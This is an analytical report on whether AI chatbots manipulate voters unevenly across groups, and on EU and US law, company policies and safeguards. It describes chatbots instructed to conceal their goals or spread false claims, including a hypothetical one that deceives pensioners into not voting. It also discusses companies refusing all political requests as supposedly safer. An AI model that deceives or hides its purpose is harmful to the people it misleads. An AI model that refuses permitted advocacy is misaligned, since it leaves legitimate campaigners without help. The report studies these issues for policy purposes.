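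If nobody could mention vulnerability, it would be harder to object to advertisers who target 14-year-olds when they feel worthless. But naming the specific weakness is more accurate, and less insulting, than naming a demographic group. "People who have no way to check this claim" describes a problem that a persuader can exploit, while "people without degrees" includes many who can check the claim and leaves out many who can't.

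### Whether every effective message exploits something

Even an accurate message has to be framed in some way. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. A surgeon has to mention one of these figures first, so it may seem unfair to call either choice manipulative.

The encyclopedia answers this with an analogy. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to push a rival for a job out the door. Similarly, a chatbot has to put some fact first, but that doesn't justify choosing the order that misleads people most.

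The objection is partly right, because many influences that don't work through reasons, such as dressing well for a job interview, seem harmless. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation is a matter of degree and not typically bad, since small manipulations help people get along. If he is right, we need to ask how much of a message's effect depends on a weakness.

Experiments can give a rough answer by removing the weakness and measuring the remaining persuasive effect. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide its goal, its effect fell by about half. The remaining effect can't have depended on people not knowing the goal. But manipulation may not account for the whole drop, because learning about the concealment may also have made people distrust sound arguments. Researchers could similarly test the role of false claims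 by removing them from a chatbot's messages and measuring how much less it persuades.

### Which uneven effects are evidence of manipulation

The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that in many practical cases, identifying the feature that makes people suspect manipulation matters more than agreeing on a definition of it. When AI shifts one group's views more than another's, this means finding out why.

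A large difference in how far groups shift is not enough to show manipulation. Chatbots often move opponents of a position further than other people, perhaps partly because opponents have more room to move. A group may also shift more because it uses chatbots more often or knew fewer of the facts beforehand. None of these explanations is evidence that anyone exploited a weakness, and neither is one party gaining more votes.

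Other differences between groups are much better evidence of manipulation. It would be worrying if false claims persuaded one group as much as true ones while another group rejected the false ones, if a chatbot gave one group less accurate information, or if an effect in one group mostly disappeared once people learned who was behind the chatbot and what its purpose was. Applying laws that forbid exploiting vulnerabilities also requires this kind of evidence, since a subgroup effect alone does not show that the group is vulnerable.

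Whether persuasion is manipulation also depends on what the persuader knows. Suppose a campaign's chatbot is unusually persuasive to recently bereaved people. If the campaign has never looked at the results by group, it may be careless, but it has not singled them out. If it sees the result and starts looking for more bereaved people to contact, it is deliberately exploiting their grief, even though the chatbot and its effect on each person haven't changed.

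Nor do equal effects rule out manipulation, since a dishonest campaign could mislead every group equally.

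## Laws, company rules and other safeguards

European law bans manipulative AI in general and, separately, AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The general ban can apply even if a chatbot misleads every group equally, while the ban on exploitation requires evidence about the people exploited. American rules deal mostly with disclosure and the political slant of models the government buys.

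### The European bans on manipulation and exploitation

Both bans are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose current text appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*. The general ban has four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These materially distort people's behaviour, by design or in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
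3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also applies only if the exploitation distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but it covers any technique. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation".

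If a chatbot moved older people's opinions by 12 points and younger people's by 6, that result alone would not show a breach of either ban. The larger effect would not prove that older people were vulnerable, people's opinions can change without their behaviour changing, and even a changed vote would not obviously cause anyone significant harm. The case would be much clearer if a chatbot tricked isolated pensioners into staying at home by telling them that they would lose their benefits if they voted.

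The list of vulnerabilities does not include party affiliation, personality or trust in AI. Loneliness might count as a social situation, but the article does not mention it. This ban therefore does not cover many of the characteristics researchers have studied as moderators, although the general ban still protects everyone.

The EU AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. Responsibility for enforcement is split among many national bodies.

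### Campaign chatbots as high-risk systems

The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, so they must undergo a risk assessment before going on the EU market. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples. A chatbot that talks with voters on behalf of a party to win their support is high-risk, as is a tool that recommends parties that match a voter's opinions. A tool that drafts slogans for campaign staff to review is not high-risk, because voters don't interact with it directly.

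These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A campaign chatbot already on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by European Partnership for Democracy, analyses the Commission's draft guidelines. To fall in the category under these guidelines, a system must be aimed at influencing elections and not "merely be incidentally capable of it". A chatbot is outside the category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or providing only neutral facts about elections. A chatbot without them may count as a voter advice tool, but the organisation finds the draft unclear on this and wants an explicit rule. The Commission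 plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

The draft gives companies a reason to make their chatbots refuse political questions, although Aldahoul and colleagues detected no persuasive effect from models that were not instructed to persuade. The draft also has a gap, because an unintended political lean would not by itself make a system high-risk.

### Limits on targeting political advertising

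The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained that person's explicit consent to use it specifically for political advertising. They also may not build profiles from sensitive data, which includes political opinions, ethnic origin, religion and health.

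An opinion piece by Euronews (2025) predicted that this would effectively end personalised political advertising. That overstates the effect, since campaigns can still target people by age or location with their consent.

The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advertisement only to certain people or to exclude certain people. It therefore clearly covers choosing whom to contact, which the British experiments suggest matters much more than tailoring the message. Parties may still write to their own members and subscribers, as long as they do not use personal data to select among them.

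How the regulation applies to a campaign chatbot that adapts during a conversation is less clear. If each reply counts as an advertisement addressed to one person, a chatbot that works out a voter's politics and tailors its arguments to them may be building a profile from sensitive data, which would be illegal even with consent. If only the opening message counts, the campaign could tailor the rest of the conversation.

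Campaigns and platforms that target people must also disclose which groups they chose and why, what kinds of data they used and whether AI was involved. They must assess the risks to fundamental rights each year and publish the results. These disclosures can show that a campaign targeted pensioners, but not whether pensioners changed their views more than other people.

### How the advertising rules silenced legitimate campaigns

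Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn do not carry political advertisements in the EU, and Google and Meta withdrew from that market in response to the EU's regulation on political advertising. According to *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* (Calabrese, 2026), the regulation requires fairly little of charities and campaign groups, mainly that they supply information for labels, but they can't comply with it on platforms that refuse their advertisements.

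Facebook froze some groups' existing campaigns. Groups have found that they may be allowed to run advertisements saying "donate to organisation X" but not "support our work on climate change". Some now promote branded merchandise because they can't promote their policies, and others warn that they would have to lay off staff if they couldn't raise money online. Meta also defines political advertising more broadly than the law does, including advertisements about social issues with no link to an election or a bill.

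After the withdrawal, paid political influence continued on Meta's platforms in Hungary in forms that were harder to track, according to the civil liberties group Liberties. Platforms have also shut down their archives of political advertisements, so researchers can see less than before. AI companies could repeat this pattern if they refuse all political requests because they consider that safer than distinguishing honest advocacy from manipulation.

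### American rules

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, the models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers must not build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them. Guidance for agencies followed in December 2025. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report from that month that companies selling AI to the government would have to measure the AI's political bias.

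That requirement covers what a model writes, not how people respond to it. A model could give neutral answers by default and still be highly persuasive when a campaign instructs it to argue for one side.

State laws deal mainly with deception. By the end of 2025, more than half of the states had laws on AI-generated election media, many of which require a label on altered images, audio or video. These laws generally do not cover a written conversation without fake media. A 2018 California law could cover some of these conversations, because it bans using a bot to influence someone's vote online while deliberately misleading them about whether it is a bot. But it defines "online" as appearing on a public website or app, so a campaign's text messages may fall outside it.

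Free speech law limits how much further states can go. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds. A ban on persuasive but truthful chatbots would probably be harder to defend.

### What AI companies allow

Companies can restrict political uses of AI that governments can't, and their rules differ. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies banned political campaigning, lobbying and efforts to discourage voting. Anthropic had similar bans on campaigning and lobbying until September 2025, when it narrowed them to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. In 2024, Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would answer about elections.

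In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, allowed them to write persuasive political content for a general audience but not content that exploited the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group. OpenAI issued a new version of the document in October 2026.

A company's ban on using its model for campaigning prevents one-sided persuasion only if campaigns have no alternative, but they can switch to another company's model or run an open one themselves. Large campaigns can do this more easily than small charities, so a strict ban by one company could widen the gap between them. Following the Commission's distinction between drafting tools and chatbots would allow more legitimate advocacy. A company could help anyone write a leaflet that a person will check and send, while placing stricter conditions on models that argue with voters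 directly.

Companies also differ in how they treat persuasion in their risk frameworks, which list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through usage rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Anthropic's 2025 framework set no threshold for persuasion. None of the three frameworks set a limit on differences in persuasive effect between groups or committed the company to reporting them. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories, including all three companies, to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

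### Safeguards against hidden motives and slant

In most experiments, an "AI" label barely changes how much a message persuades. The AI Act still requires companies to mark AI-generated content, and the grace period for systems released before August 2026 ended on 2 December. The labels are required because people are entitled to know when content is AI-generated, whether or not it changes their response.

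Disclosing the speaker's purpose has a larger effect. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed a chatbot's instructions, its persuasive effect fell by about half. The political advertising regulation similarly requires each advertisement to identify its sponsor and the election or law it concerns. But people who learn that the sponsor is a party they oppose may discount sound arguments too. Disclosure could therefore make persuasion more honest but also more uneven between parties.

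Limits on personal data would do little to reduce persuasion, because personalisation adds little to it. They are easier to justify as privacy protection. Switching off memory for political questions would also remove the slight lean towards the user's own party that the Algorithms+Elections Project found in ChatGPT's answers. Users would lose some useful context, though, such as which policies they had already asked about.

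Balanced defaults protect people who ask an assistant for help without expecting it to take sides. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political even-handedness. Anthropic's test compared a model's answers to matching requests from the left and the right. But balance can mislead if one side has much stronger evidence. A balanced default also doesn't protect people from a campaign that instructs the model to argue for one side.

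### Checking accuracy

Accuracy checks address the clearest harm, false claims, which listeners seldom notice. They do not catch a chatbot that presents only the true facts favouring its side. They may also affect the parties unequally. In the American election experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot was rated less accurate, so a filter might block more of its claims. That would be fair if the claims were false, but one-sidedness also lowered some ratings. A filter should therefore check claims individually, and people should be able to appeal its decisions.

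Companies can compare accuracy between groups far more cheaply than persuasion, because measuring accuracy doesn't require human participants. They can use software to simulate users of different ages or political parties asking the same questions. Suppose 10 per cent of the AI's claims to one group are false, and 12 per cent of its claims to another. Detecting that difference 80 per cent of the time takes about 3,800 claims per group, or just over 100 conversations at 37 claims each. In practice it would take more, because errors tend to cluster in the same conversations.

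### Protecting minors

The political advertising regulation bans using people's personal data to target them if they are at least a year below the voting age. Where the voting age is 18, this protects people until about their seventeenth birthday. However, the ban applies only if the advertiser or platform is reasonably certain of the person's age, and neither has to collect more data to find out. Stricter age checks would protect more teenagers but would also require adults to hand over more personal information.

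Such a rule makes sense even without experimental evidence that teenagers are unusually susceptible. The main political experiments included only adults, so waiting for that evidence would leave teenagers unprotected. Campaigns would also lose little, since people that young can't vote in the next few months.

### Teaching people how models are made

Governments and companies could help people resist persuasion by chatbots instead of restricting the chatbots. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose between two replies as a system trained on human preferences would. They also learn how models can pick up stereotypes, and how models use emotional appeals and personalisation to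 persuade.

About half of the experiment's 274 American adults completed the tutorial, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then interacted with an AI agent that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without naming a cause, or recommended hotels while promoting some as "featured". The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent (95 per cent interval 4 to 65). For example, if half of the people who watched the video were persuaded, about 37 per cent of those who took the tutorial would be.

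This is promising but weak evidence (p = 0.045), and none of the tasks was political. The tutorial also seems to have made people resist requests in general, because the share who were persuaded fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a genuine charity. Fan and colleagues point out that among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no cause. But the tutorial may have changed who chose to pay, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups being compared are similar. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a loss of trust probably does not explain the result.

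The experiment had fewer than 50 people in each combination of training and task, too few to show whether the tutorial helps some groups more than others. As with partisan warnings, even a tutorial that helps everyone equally could make persuasion more uneven if some groups, such as graduates, are more likely to take it.

Since the July 2026 amendments, European law has required companies only to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. It does not require them to train the public.

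### Measuring persuasion by group

A company could also test a model on people before release and report the persuasive effect for each group. A basic test is affordable. Under the earlier sample-size assumptions, detecting a 5-point difference between two equal groups takes about 2,000 people. If each takes half an hour and earns £12 an hour, paying them would cost £12,000. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 12,500 people and cost £75,000. The cost rises quickly if the company wants precise results for many groups, issues and models.

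A small test can be worse than none because it can give false reassurance. With 500 people and the same assumptions, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of equal size is about 7 points, so a company could truthfully report "no significant difference" when one group moved 5 points further than the other. Reports should therefore give the margin of error and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.

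Group data also creates privacy risks. The amended AI Act allows companies to process sensitive data to detect bias, but only if other data isn't enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. For ordinary chatbots, this permission doesn't create a duty to look for bias. Asking consenting volunteers in an experiment about their politics is less intrusive than inferring the politics of millions of users from their chats.

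Publishing detailed results could also help manipulative campaigns predict who is easiest to persuade. Companies could instead publish average differences between broad groups and show the more detailed predictions only to regulators or independent auditors.

Auditors are needed because a company has little reason to publicise that its model misleads a group. Under the political advertising regulation, approved researchers, journalists and civil society groups can request information about targeting free of charge. This helps only where a company still offers political advertising. To audit a chatbot, they need access to the product that people use, including its memory, and permission to publish what they find. They would still need an experiment to learn whether slanted answers change anyone's mind.

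### Which safeguards need proof of group differences

Most safeguards do not depend on showing that some groups are easier to persuade than others, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main limit or cost | Proof of group differences needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | People may not know they are talking to AI | Barely reduces persuasion | No |
| Disclosure of sponsor and purpose | Hidden motives | Can weaken sound arguments | No |
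| Limits on data and memory | Loss of privacy; answers slanted towards the user's side | Less useful answers | No |
| Accuracy checks | False claims | Miss misleading omissions | No |
| Balanced defaults | Unannounced slant | Can create false balance | No |
| Refusal to campaign | One-sided private persuasion | Blocks legitimate advocacy | No |
| Protection of minors | Targeting of children | Age checks collect more data | No |
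| Public training | Poor understanding of AI | Uneven take-up; may increase resistance to good arguments | Only to prioritise a group |
| Subgroup reporting | Unnoticed differences | Large samples and sensitive data | No, since its purpose is to look for them |
| Independent audits | Companies' selective reporting | Auditors need access | No |
| Special restrictions for one adult group | Exploitation of that group | Can be patronising and deprive people of information | Yes |

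Restrictions that apply only to certain groups of adults need the strongest evidence because they treat those adults as less able to judge arguments than others. For example, the Polish election experiment would not support a rule that kept campaign chatbots away from people over 65, because it found that older voters were persuaded less. Before adopting a rule for one group, lawmakers would need evidence that chatbots exploit a weakness that is more common in that group, and that a rule protecting everyone would not solve the problem.
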